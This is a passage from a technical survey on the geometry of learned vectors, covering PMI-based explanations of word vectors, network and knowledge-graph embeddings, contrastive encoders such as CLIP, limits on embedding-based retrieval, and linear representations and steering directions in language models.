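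The second case is the night sky. Earlier work found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the strongest three dimensions should form a sphere, and the next five should hold waves with more ripples. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, positions on the sphere have an average cosine of 0.92 with the true positions, against 0.12 when Storan and colleagues shuffled the objects. The next waves are weaker, at 0.73. Five of the seven models they examined have the waves in the predicted order.

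The fit is looser than for the chords. In Mistral, the first two groups each span four dimensions instead of three and five, partly because the strongest dimension mostly separates stars from constellations. Grouping pairs of objects by their angle in the sky accounts for about half of the variation in the model's dot products.

Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. They found no sign of it in ordinary Wikipedia text, so they searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose co-occurrence counts correlated significantly with positions in the sky. In these four books, which contain 131,000 words, the cosine with the true positions was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. This is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the books for a property closely related to the result. The result shows that the word counts of some writing contain a map of the sky, but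 not that language models got their map from such counts rather than, say, from explicit descriptions of where the stars are.

### Interacting attributes and hierarchies

All these theories assume the attribute or the symmetry, and none identifies which attributes English words have. The attribute model also predicts exactly parallel offsets, so noise and violated assumptions must account for the much weaker alignment in trained vectors.

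Even if attributes are correlated, as when most royal words in a language are masculine, offsets stay equal as long as each attribute adds its own fixed amount to PMI. Offsets can differ when one attribute changes the effect of another. Suppose gender matters more among royal words, so that the ratio of "king" with itself is 2.0 instead of 1.8 and its ratio with "queen" is 1.0 instead of 1.2, with the same changes for "queen". The probabilities still add up to 1, but the offset from "king" to "queen" becomes (−0.693, 0.693, −0.405, 0.405), while the offset from "man" to "woman" stays at (−0.405, 0.405, −0.405, 0.405). The two offsets are now about 15 degrees apart. Korchinski and colleagues assume there are no such interactions, and their tests with random noise and randomly missing words don't cover systematic ones.

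Words with several senses, such as "bank", also break the rule, because the logarithm of a mixture isn't a sum of contributions from attributes.

Hierarchies are harder still to explain. Breed is an attribute of dogs but has no value for "trombone", so whether one attribute applies depends on another. Korchinski and colleagues extend their model to attributes with a neutral value, and the main patterns remain if neutrality itself has only a small effect on co-occurrence. But the extension lets any word be neutral on any attribute, so it doesn't capture that breed applies only to dogs. Other researchers have found regular geometric arrangements for such categories in language models, and neither the attribute model nor the symmetry theory explains them. Korchinski and colleagues leave open whether co-occurrence alone is enough to study hierarchies.

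## Knowledge graphs, networks and contrastive encoders

The explanation of word vectors depends on two conditions. Training has to fit something like PMI, and the relation has to affect which items occur together in the data. Word vectors encode gender because gender affects which words occur near "king" and "queen". Vectors learned from networks, databases of facts, images or whole sentences should have the same geometry to the extent that both conditions hold.

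### Random walks as sentences

DeepWalk turns a network, such as a network of friendships, into something like text. It starts with one person, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. It treats each walk as a sentence and each person as a word, and trains the skip-gram model on these sentences.

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, worked out which PMI values such walks produce. Take a window of one step. Let $d_i$ be the number of friends of person $i$, $V$ the sum of these numbers over the whole network, and $A_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i$ and $j$ are friends and 0 otherwise. A long walk spends a share $d_i/V$ of its time at person $i$, and a share $A_{ij}/V$ of its steps lead from $i$ to $j$. With enough dimensions and $k$ random draws per real pair, the optimum is therefore

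$$x_i\cdot y_j=\log\frac{V A_{ij}}{d_i\,d_j}-\log k$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the target and context vectors. In a network of 10,000 friendships, $V$ is 20,000. Two friends who have ten friends each get a ratio of 200, but if one of them has 1,000 friends the ratio is only 2. A link to a very popular person carries little information, much as the word "the" does in text.

For a window of $T$ steps, the formula averages over walks of one to $T$ steps, so two people who have never met can have a high PMI because they share friends. The averaging also shrinks negative eigenvalues, which cause trouble in the PMI matrices of words. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the one-step table becomes $(\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^T)/T$, and when $\lambda$ is negative the terms alternate in sign and partly cancel. In a citation network that Qiu and colleagues examined, the lowest eigenvalue was −0.971,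 and averaging over ten steps shrinks it to about −0.013. The formula then takes logarithms, which can change the eigenvalues again.

They then dropped the walks and factorised the matrix directly, setting any negative logarithms to zero. The resulting vectors predicted labels such as bloggers' interests better than those from DeepWalk and a related method, with relative improvements of up to 50%. The walks seem to matter only for estimating the matrix.

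So network vectors meet the first condition about as well as word vectors do, but the second condition limits them more. A list of friendships reflects shared interests, because people with the same interests tend to befriend each other. It reflects who manages whom only to the extent that managing someone changes who else you know.

### Facts instead of text

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each stored as a subject, an explicitly labelled relation and an object, such as (London, capital of, UK). These databases have large gaps. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (Balažević, 2021) reports that the knowledge graph Freebase lists no place of birth for 71% of the people in it and no parents for 94%. Researchers therefore train models to predict missing facts, a task called link prediction. The models represent each entity as a vector and each relation as a transformation,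 and score a fact by how close the transformed subject vector is to the object vector.

The training target for a knowledge graph isn't much like PMI, because the database lists a fact once or not at all, whereas "king" and "queen" can occur together any number of times. Training raises the scores of listed facts and lowers those of random alternatives. With enough dimensions, the optimal score for any unlisted fact would therefore be as low as possible, whether the fact is absurd or just missing from the database. Any difference between the scores of absurd and missing facts has to come from compression, which forces entities with similar facts to share structure.

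Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, nonetheless expect the geometry of word vectors to carry over. Their premise is that the same latent features of a word affect both its neighbours in text and the facts about it. They ask what transformation would take the word vector of a subject to the word vectors of all its objects, and sort relations by the answer:

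- In a *relatedness* relation, the two words share associations with some set of context words, as "milk" and "cheese" do with "dairy" and "breakfast". Their vectors should agree within the part of the space that represents those associations, and may differ elsewhere.
- In a *specialisation*, the subject has the object's associations plus some of its own. "Leipzig" is an urban centre, with further associations that most urban centres lack.
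- In a *context shift*, both words have associations that the other lacks, as with "aircraft" and "cabin".

To test for relatedness, a model can multiply both vectors by a matrix $P$ that keeps only the relevant part of the space, then take the dot product:

$$(Pe_s)\cdot(Pe_o)=e_s^\top M e_o\qquad\qquad M=P^\top P$$

Here $e_s$ and $e_o$ are the vectors of subject and object, and $M$ is symmetric. Specialisations and context shifts also need an offset $r$ for the associations gained or lost, so the quantity that should be small is

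$$\lVert Pe_s+r-Pe_o\rVert^2$$

The matrix $P$ removes one obstacle to a shared offset in word analogies. Chicago and Springfield can have the same offset to Illinois if $P$ discards whatever distinguishes the two cities.

An offset and a symmetric matrix cannot replace each other. Suppose that two entities are related whenever their first coordinates match. Then (1, 5) is related to (1, −3), and (2, 0) to (2, 4), but the offsets are (0, −8) and (0, 4), so no single offset fits both pairs. A symmetric matrix alone gives "London is the capital of the UK" and "the UK is the capital of London" the same score.

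### Relation by relation

This leads to predictions about existing models, which differ in the parts they have:

| Model | Parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | offset | $-\lVert e_s+r-e_o\rVert^2$ |
| MuRE-I | offset, biases | $-\lVert e_s+r-e_o\rVert^2+b_s+b_o$ |
| DistMult | diagonal matrix | $e_s^\top R\,e_o$ |
| TuckER | full matrix | $e_s^\top R\,e_o$ |
| MuRE | matrix, offset, biases | $-\lVert Re_s+r-e_o\rVert^2+b_s+b_o$ |

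Models with only a matrix should do well on relatedness and badly on the rest, models with only an offset should struggle with relatedness, and MuRE should do best overall. Allen and colleagues tested this on WN18RR, a knowledge graph of 40,943 word senses. For each held-out fact, they replaced the subject or the object with every other entity and counted how often the true fact ranked in the top ten. These are the results for eight of the ten relations they analysed, with the overall figures:

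| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE-I | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb group ("hatch", "incubate") | relatedness | .87 | .95 | .97 | .97 | .97 |
| Derived form ("question", "inquire") | relatedness | .93 | .96 | .96 | .96 | .97 |
| See also ("clean", "tidy") | relatedness | .59 | .73 | .67 | .72 | .73 |
| Instance of ("Leipzig", "urban centre") | specialisation | .22 | .52 | .47 | .53 | .54 |
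| Kind of ("land reform", "reform") | specialisation | .02 | .20 | .19 | .20 | .28 |
| Topic ("quark", "physics") | context shift | .19 | .43 | .42 | .45 | .53 |
| Has member ("genus Carya", "pecan tree") | context shift | .04 | .38 | .30 | .39 | .39 |
| Has part ("aircraft", "cabin") | context shift | .04 | .31 | .28 | .29 | .35 |
| All relations | | .38 | .52 | .51 | .53 | .57 |

MuRE is best or joint best on every row, as predicted, and the relatedness relations are the easiest for every model. The results are weaker evidence against offsets than TransE's very low score suggests. Giving TransE a bias for each entity raises its overall score from .38 to .52, slightly above DistMult's, and adding a matrix as well gains only another .05. The biases are unrelated to the geometry of relations, but they let the score rise above zero, which TransE's can't, so a model can treat it as the log odds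 that a fact is true. The offset model with biases also beats DistMult on "see also", a relatedness relation, where the theory predicts the reverse.

A second test had the models classify each fact as true or false, and its results fit the theory better. MuRE classified 22% of the held-out "kind of" facts as true and MuRE-I 15%, while DistMult and TuckER each classified 2% as true. For "has part", the figures were over 20% for the offset models and under 10% for the matrix models. MuRE-I also classified far too many false facts as true. From samples of the unlisted facts that the models classified as true, Allen and colleagues estimate that 31% were correct for MuRE-I and 73% for MuRE.

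On NELL-995, a knowledge graph with 200 relations, MuRE-I scored .48 overall, DistMult .51, and TuckER and MuRE both .52. DistMult did best on all three relatedness relations examined, such as the one linking sports teams that play each other.

The vectors and matrices also have the expected form. On a scale where 1 means perfectly symmetric, TuckER's matrices score at least .50 for relatedness relations and at most .13 for the others. MuRE's offsets have lengths of .69 to .97 for relatedness relations and 1.03 to 2.11 for the others. The paper reports that relatedness relations have shorter offsets in every model that uses offsets, but in TransE the offset for "see also" is longer than those for "has member" and "has part".

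These properties are only weak evidence of a link to word vectors, because they would hold for vectors from any source. An offset that represents a relation holding in both directions must be zero, as with synonyms, and a matrix that represents such a relation must be symmetric.

 

Allen and colleagues left out an eleventh relation, "similar to", because its three test facts were training facts with subject and object swapped. Two of the relatedness relations, "verb group" and "derived form", also hold in both directions, so the same shortcut could be raising their scores. All three relatedness relations may also be easier to predict because they are far less hierarchical than the other seven, and all these models handle hierarchies badly.

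Allen and colleagues argue that word vectors would be one solution to the training problem of a model like MuRE. But the conditions they give are necessary for a relation to hold, not sufficient, so word vectors might also score false facts highly, which training penalises. A more direct test of the shared structure would be to fix the entity vectors to word vectors learned from text and train only the relations.

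### The optimum of contrastive training

Encoders for images and sentences are closer to word2vec. An encoder is a network that computes a vector from an input, so it also works for inputs it has never seen. Contrastive learning trains it to pick the true partner of an input, such as the caption of a photo, out of a set of random candidates. The standard loss is called InfoNCE. With $y_0$ as the true partner of $x$, $y_1$ to $y_K$ as random candidates, and $s(x,y)$ as the score, usually a dot product or cosine of the two vectors, it is

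$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}e^{s(x,y_i)}}$$

To find the best scores, imagine the candidates in shuffled order. If $y_i$ is the true partner, the probability of drawing this set is $p(y_i\mid x)$ times the product of $p(y_j)$ over all the others. Dividing by the product of $p(y_j)$ over the whole set, which is the same for every $i$, leaves $p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y_i\text{ is the true partner})=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

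The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these, so $e^{s(x,y)}$ must be proportional to the ratio. Taking logarithms gives

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+c(x)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be anything that doesn't depend on the candidate. Suppose that one caption is eight times as likely with a certain photo as by chance, and two others are exactly as likely as by chance. The correct probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 produce them, and so do 7.08, 5 and 5.

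CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, is trained to pick both the caption for each image and the image for each caption. The extra term therefore can't depend on either input, so it is a constant, like word2vec's $\log k$.

### Inputs that never repeat

The target is the same as for words, but a word like "king" occurs thousands of times in a large corpus, while a photo usually occurs once, with one caption. In a dataset of a million distinct pairs, the PMI of each true pair is log 1,000,000, or 13.8, and the PMI of every other combination is minus infinity. Such a table can't show that two photos of cats are more alike than a photo of a cat and a photo of a bridge.

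That information has to come from the encoder, which applies the same computation to every input and so tends to give similar vectors to inputs with similar pixels or wording. *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Saunshi and colleagues that, for typical datasets, no argument that ignores the encoder's architecture can show that doing well on the contrastive task guarantees useful vectors. The co-occurrence table and the number of dimensions explain most of the geometry for word2vec, but not for an image encoder.

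Many encoders also scale their vectors to length 1, which limits scores to between −1 and 1, while PMI has no lower limit. Without further scaling, even a perfect arrangement would give the true partner a probability of only 7% with 100 random candidates. Models usually divide the cosine by a small number called the temperature, which widens the range. Bizeul and colleagues report that bounded cosines give better vectors than unbounded dot products, although dot products could fit PMI more closely. Similarly, Levy and Goldberg's matrix compression did well on tests of meaning even though it missed word2vec's optimum by a wide margin.

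### What counts as a pair

Word vectors are trained on words that occur together in text, whereas researchers often create the training pairs for images from single photos. They crop a photo at random, flip it or change its colours, and treat two altered versions as a matching pair.

Bizeul and colleagues describe this with a latent-variable model. An unobserved variable $y$ determines the content of an image, such as which object it shows. A second variable $z$, sampled from a cluster of values around $y$, determines the style, such as position and colour. The image is sampled given $z$. Two partners share $y$, but their values of $z$ are sampled independently.

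In such a model, if an image $x$ makes its content $y$ clear, then $p(x^+\mid x)$, the distribution of its possible partners, depends only on $y$. Two images with the same content therefore have the same PMI with every other image, however much their styles differ. If the vectors of those other images span the space, the two images must get the same vector at the PMI optimum. This is the limiting case of the definition of similarity for words, where the induced distributions are identical.

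Bizeul and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing training objectives. The objective for their full model favours vectors that lie near the centre of their cluster and contain enough detail to reconstruct the image. Contrastive training replaces the reconstruction term with one that favours spreading the vectors out, which separates the clusters but lets each one shrink to a point.

Real encoders don't go that far. When Bizeul and colleagues trained networks to redraw images from their vectors, the vectors from methods of this kind had lost much of the orientation and colour. Their own method, SimVAE, restores reconstruction to the training. It predicted hair colour in photos of faces better than every rival, and they report a 14.8% advantage on such style tasks. It was worse at recognising objects in CIFAR10, a set of small photos, where it got 51.8% correct against 69.7% for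 the best rival. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of modelling whole images.

So if the random alterations change colour, closeness will largely ignore colour. Someone who needs to match paint samples should train on different pairs.

### Sums of concepts in CLIP

CLIP's vectors also have additive structure. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, study sets of phrases that combine concepts, such as three colours with two objects. They call the phrases' vectors decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per concept and a common vector:

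$$u_{\text{blue bike}}=u_0+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{bike}}$$

They prove that this holds exactly when the model treats colour and object as independent given any image, provided the image vectors span the space. In their version of the model, the dot product of a phrase vector and an image vector is the logarithm of the pair's joint probability, plus a constant. As in Korchinski and colleagues' attribute model, the probabilities of independent factors multiply, so their vectors add.

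Trager and colleagues compute the vector for "blue" in this formula by averaging the vectors of all phrases that contain "blue" and subtracting the average of the whole set. They call the result an ideal word, and it isn't the same as CLIP's vector for the word "blue". When they gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected the meaning of "green". But the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced houses that were green in colour.

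They also used ideal words to label images. On MIT-States, a dataset with 28,175 possible combinations of attribute and object, comparing each image with a vector for every full phrase found the right combination 7.7% of the time. Using sums of 360 ideal words instead raised this to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, ideal words did slightly worse than full phrases, at 10.8% against 12.4%. Sums therefore keep most of what CLIP's phrase vectors contribute to this task, though full phrases also label few images correctly. Even if colour and object are not exactly independent, sums give the same answer as full phrases when the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever object the phrase names.

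Searching for photos of a particular item of clothing is a better test of offsets. Trager and colleagues took the text vector for a phrase such as "a person wearing a shirt", subtracted the average vector of shirt photos and added the average vector of five photos of the particular shirt. They scored the search by averaging one over the rank of the right photo and multiplying by 100. Their method scored 37.0, against 17.6 for the text alone and 28.4 for an earlier method that needed extra training. Without the subtraction, it scored 22.1. Image and text vectors in CLIP are not well aligned, but an offset between images seems to mean much the same when added to a text vector.

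Sums have a firm limit, however. For decomposable vectors and any image, the scores obey

$$s(\text{blue car})+s(\text{red house})=s(\text{red car})+s(\text{blue house})$$

In a photo of a blue car in front of a red house, "blue car" and "red house" are true, and "red car" and "blue house" are false. Under the additive pattern, the true phrases can't both score higher than the false ones. Colour and object aren't independent in such a photo, so the encoder has to depart from that pattern to score the phrases correctly.

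### When are two sentences close?

Sentence encoders turn a whole text into one vector, and search systems use them to match questions with passages. At the PMI optimum, two passages have the same vector if they go equally well with every possible partner, even if they aren't paraphrases. When the partners are questions, "the drug lowers blood pressure" and "the drug does not lower blood pressure" may well be close, because both answer "does the drug lower blood pressure?" Similarly, the word vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close because the words appear in similar contexts. Training on pairs that people have labeled as paraphrases should separate contradictory sentences better.

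A plain sum of word vectors ignores word order, so it is identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". An encoder that reads the words in order can tell them apart, but doing so lowers its training loss only when the reversed sentence is among the candidates. If 1,000 candidates are drawn at random from a million sentences, a given sentence is included about one time in a thousand, so an encoder could come close to the lowest possible loss while mostly ignoring who bit whom.

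An experiment with synonyms measures part of the difference between having close vectors and being paraphrases. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built a test called LIMIT from short invented profiles that list what a person likes, with questions such as "who likes apples?" In one version, they replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", but kept the questions the same. BM25, a standard search method that counts matching words, lost more than 89% of its score, while the encoder Qwen3 Embedding lost 38.9%.

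The encoder clearly represents more than wording, but if closeness meant paraphrase, the change should have reduced its performance only slightly. Some of the drop is justified, since the replacements included broader terms that aren't true synonyms.

### What a fixed dimension rules out

LIMIT's main purpose was to test whether vectors have enough dimensions for search. Weller and colleagues ask how many dimensions $d$ it takes for every set of $k$ documents, out of $n$, to be the top results of some query. They require each document in the set to beat every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$, with all vectors of length 1. Queries for two different sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives

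$$\binom{n}{k}\le\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)^d$$

With a million documents, sets of ten and $\gamma=0.1$, this requires at least 52 dimensions. Sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest encoders.

The larger figure is misleading because no number of dimensions would be enough for it. The gap between a set and the rest can't exceed the distance between their average vectors. For a typical set that distance is at most about $1/\sqrt k$, so $\gamma$ can't be much above $1/(2\sqrt k)$. It can't reach 0.1 once the sets have more than about 25 documents.

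Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that for sets of $k$ documents out of $n$, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient for margins of the best possible order. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies the number of dimensions needed by only about 1.6. If the margin can be arbitrarily small, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Five dimensions are therefore enough for sets of two, but with 46 documents the known construction guarantees a margin of only about a hundred-millionth, which is useless in practice.

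These results also change how to interpret another experiment, in which Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with no encoder, and measured how many documents vectors of each dimension could handle for sets of two. Extrapolating from small cases, they put the limit at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. No such limit exists in principle, so the curve describes what their training procedure can find. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different contrastive loss, which is computed for each pair separately, succeeded in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE.

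Encoders do badly on LIMIT. The full test has 50,000 profiles and 1,000 questions, each with two right answers. Most encoders put fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports the same pattern. When the test included only the 46 relevant profiles, the best encoder still put fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 profiles and all the questions at once, answered every question correctly.

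Scores rise with the number of dimensions, but a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failure on 46 profiles, since directly optimised vectors solve the 46-profile version with only 12 dimensions. Training an encoder on similar examples barely helped, raising the share of right answers in the top ten from near zero to 2.8%. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) points out that Weller and colleagues' theory doesn't imply that LIMIT needs many dimensions.

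*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) attributes the difficulty to learning where to place the queries. It finds that encoders often perform far below what the positions of the document vectors would allow, including on realistic search benchmarks. It also proves that, even when good query positions exist, learning them can be intractable for the broad class of algorithms that learn from statistical averages over the data.

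## Vectors inside language models

word2vec stores one vector for "bank" and uses it in every sentence. A language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs. It starts from a fixed vector for the word and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feedforward network, which works on each word's vector separately. After a few layers, "bank" in a text about rivers and "bank" in a text about loans can have quite different vectors. These are contextual representations.

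The training task also differs. word2vec learns which words occur within a window, regardless of order, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. Most vectors inside the model therefore have no simple equation linking them to co-occurrence. The exception is at the output, where the reasoning about log ratios still holds.

### Log probabilities at the output

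To predict the next word, the model takes the vector of the last word after the final layer. Call it the text vector and write it $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$. Each word $y$ in the vocabulary also has a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$. The softmax turns their dot products into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{Z(x)}\qquad\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}$$

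Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)$$

The dot product is the word's log probability plus a constant that is the same for every word after that text. This is the original softmax version of skip-gram, with a whole text in place of the target word. As in that version, nothing divides by the word's overall frequency, so common words get high scores after many texts. The constant cancels when we compare two words after the same text:

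$$\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)}$$

If "queen" is 20 times as likely as "king" after "She is the", and a twentieth as likely after "He is the", the two dot products are 3.0 and −3.0.

The condition for a parallelogram follows as it did for word2vec. If the text vectors span the space, "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man" exactly when, after every text, the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" equals that of "woman" to "man". This condition is hard to meet. In a text about a chess endgame, for example, "king" may be a hundred times as likely as "queen" without any matching preference for "man". Offsets between output vectors should therefore be roughly parallel at best.

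Closeness also means something different for text vectors. Two texts with the same text vector have the same distribution over next words. This is the nearest equivalent here to an equal induced distribution, but it covers only the next word. "The cat chased the" and "The mouse ran away from the" could describe the same event, yet they call for different continuations, so their text vectors have to differ. "She was born in" and "The treaty dates from" are unrelated in meaning, but both may well be followed by a year, so their text vectors may be close. At the output, closeness therefore reflects which words are likely to come next and is a poor test of paraphrase. Earlier layers may represent meaning more directly, but the equation doesn't apply to them.

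Compression also matters in language models. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in several of the studies below, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After any text, one such vector must determine the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

### Which distinctions come first

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) work out the geometry this training produces if it continues for a very long time. They let every text vector vary freely, ignoring the network that computes it, and assume at least as many dimensions as there are words. Many words never follow a given text in the training data. Their correct probability is zero, so their scores must keep falling throughout training, while the gaps between the scores of words that do follow the text stay finite. The difference between words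 that follow a text and words that don't therefore eventually dominates the geometry.

The relevant table therefore has a 1 wherever a word follows a text at least once and a 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the average of each text's column from the entries in that column gives the data-sparsity matrix. Its strongest patterns closely match those of the trained vectors, as shown by a proof for symmetric cases and by experiments for others.

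In another example with the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", the data contain ten texts. Four can be followed only by "king" or "queen", four only by "man" or "woman", one only by "king" or "man", and one only by "queen" or "woman". The table then has two patterns, one for royalty with strength $\sqrt8=2.83$ and one for gender with strength $\sqrt2=1.41$, and the four words form an exact parallelogram. The result is the same whether "king" follows a royal text nine times as often as "queen" or equally often, because the table records only that both occur. PMI would differ between the two cases.

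Like word2vec, language models learn stronger patterns first. With small starting weights and a squared-error loss, the model in this example learns royalty in half the time it needs for gender. Zhao and Thrampoulidis couldn't prove this for the loss that language models use, but they observed the same order in experiments. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about what various organisms do. It had separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and it learned finer distinctions, such as living in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

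They also built tables from real text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from a collection of simple stories and from Wikipedia. Most single patterns had no clear meaning, but recognisable classes appeared when they grouped words by the combination of their signs on the five to seven strongest patterns. These classes included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Each such class is a region of the space defined jointly by several directions.

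The contexts in those tables were two to six words long, short enough to recur with different next words. A text of several hundred words usually occurs only once, with one next word, so it raises the same difficulty as photos that never repeat. The similarity missing from the data has to come from the network, and a theory that lets text vectors vary freely leaves the network out.

### What "linear" could mean

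The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people use the term for at least three claims. The first is that word pairs which differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", have offsets in a common direction. The second is that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, can read the concept from the text vector. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the text vector, known as steering, changes only that concept in the output.

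Their definition starts from the word pairs. A concept has an output direction $\bar\gamma$ if every pair satisfies

$$\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)=\alpha\,\bar\gamma\qquad\text{with }\alpha>0$$

The factor $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair, so this asks for parallel offsets and not for equal ones. Substituting it into the softmax equation gives the link to probes at once:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$$

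The direction that the word pairs share is also the direction that reads the concept from a text.

Steering requires a different direction, because a vector $\bar\lambda$ that changes only gender must have a positive dot product with the output direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the output direction for every concept that can vary independently of gender. If the output vectors are "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1), the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the text vector raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also makes French more likely. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but doesn't change those of "roi" over "king".

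In this example the directions for gender and French are 45 degrees apart, although the two concepts have nothing to do with each other. The angle means little, because the softmax leaves much the same freedom as word2vec's objective to stretch and skew the vectors without changing any probability. Park and colleagues therefore choose a new inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. They assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept tells us nothing about its value on another. This leads to

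$$\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The derivation leaves one free scale for each concept, and they set all of these to 1 without claiming a principle for it.

For the four words above, the covariance matrix and the result of applying its inverse to the gender direction are

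$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the steering direction (1, −1) on a larger scale. The new inner product of gender and French is 4 − 4, or zero. So the same formula makes the two concepts perpendicular and converts a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it.

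Park and colleagues tested all this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept, they averaged the offsets of all pairs but one and measured how far the remaining offset pointed along that average. Leaving that pair out matters because an offset always points partly along an average that includes it. The true pairs were substantially more aligned than 100,000 random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

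Park and colleagues tested steering on the text "Long live the". As they added more of the direction from male to female, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the odds of "King" over "king" hardly moved. Adding more of any vector must change the log odds at the output along a straight line, because they are exactly linear in the text vector. The experiment is therefore less impressive than it looks, but it does establish that a direction averaged over many word pairs also works for these particular words.

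The evidence that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions is weaker. Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the new inner product, and the exceptions were related concepts, such as the various verb forms. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that nearly perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

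The same objection applies to a sequel about concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent such a concept as a vector with a definite length, and a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or pyramid but in any number of dimensions. They report that more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word senses, fit the theory in Gemma and Llama 3. How much this fit reveals about hierarchies depends on how well unrelated sets of words would fit, and according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the polytopes are about as common as the right angles.

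### Why offsets might line up

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect shared directions. In its model, as in the attribute model of word vectors, each word has a list of yes-or-no concepts. A text settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

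If gender is independent of the other concepts, the odds of female versus male are the same after every text that leaves gender open. "Queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" then have the same dot product with all those text vectors, so the two offsets can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. This is the familiar argument from log ratios, but its independence assumption is too strict for real language. A text about nurses and a text about generals lead us to expect different genders, even when neither text specifies one.

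The second reason concerns texts that do settle the concept, and it depends on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the vectors a little at a time. Once a text has made clear that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero, so the gap between the scores must keep growing. Write $\Delta$ for the offset of one word pair, $\lambda_1$ for a text vector that settles the concept one way and $\lambda_0$ for one that settles it the other way. The relevant part of the loss is

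$$e^{-\Delta\cdot\lambda_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot\lambda_0}$$

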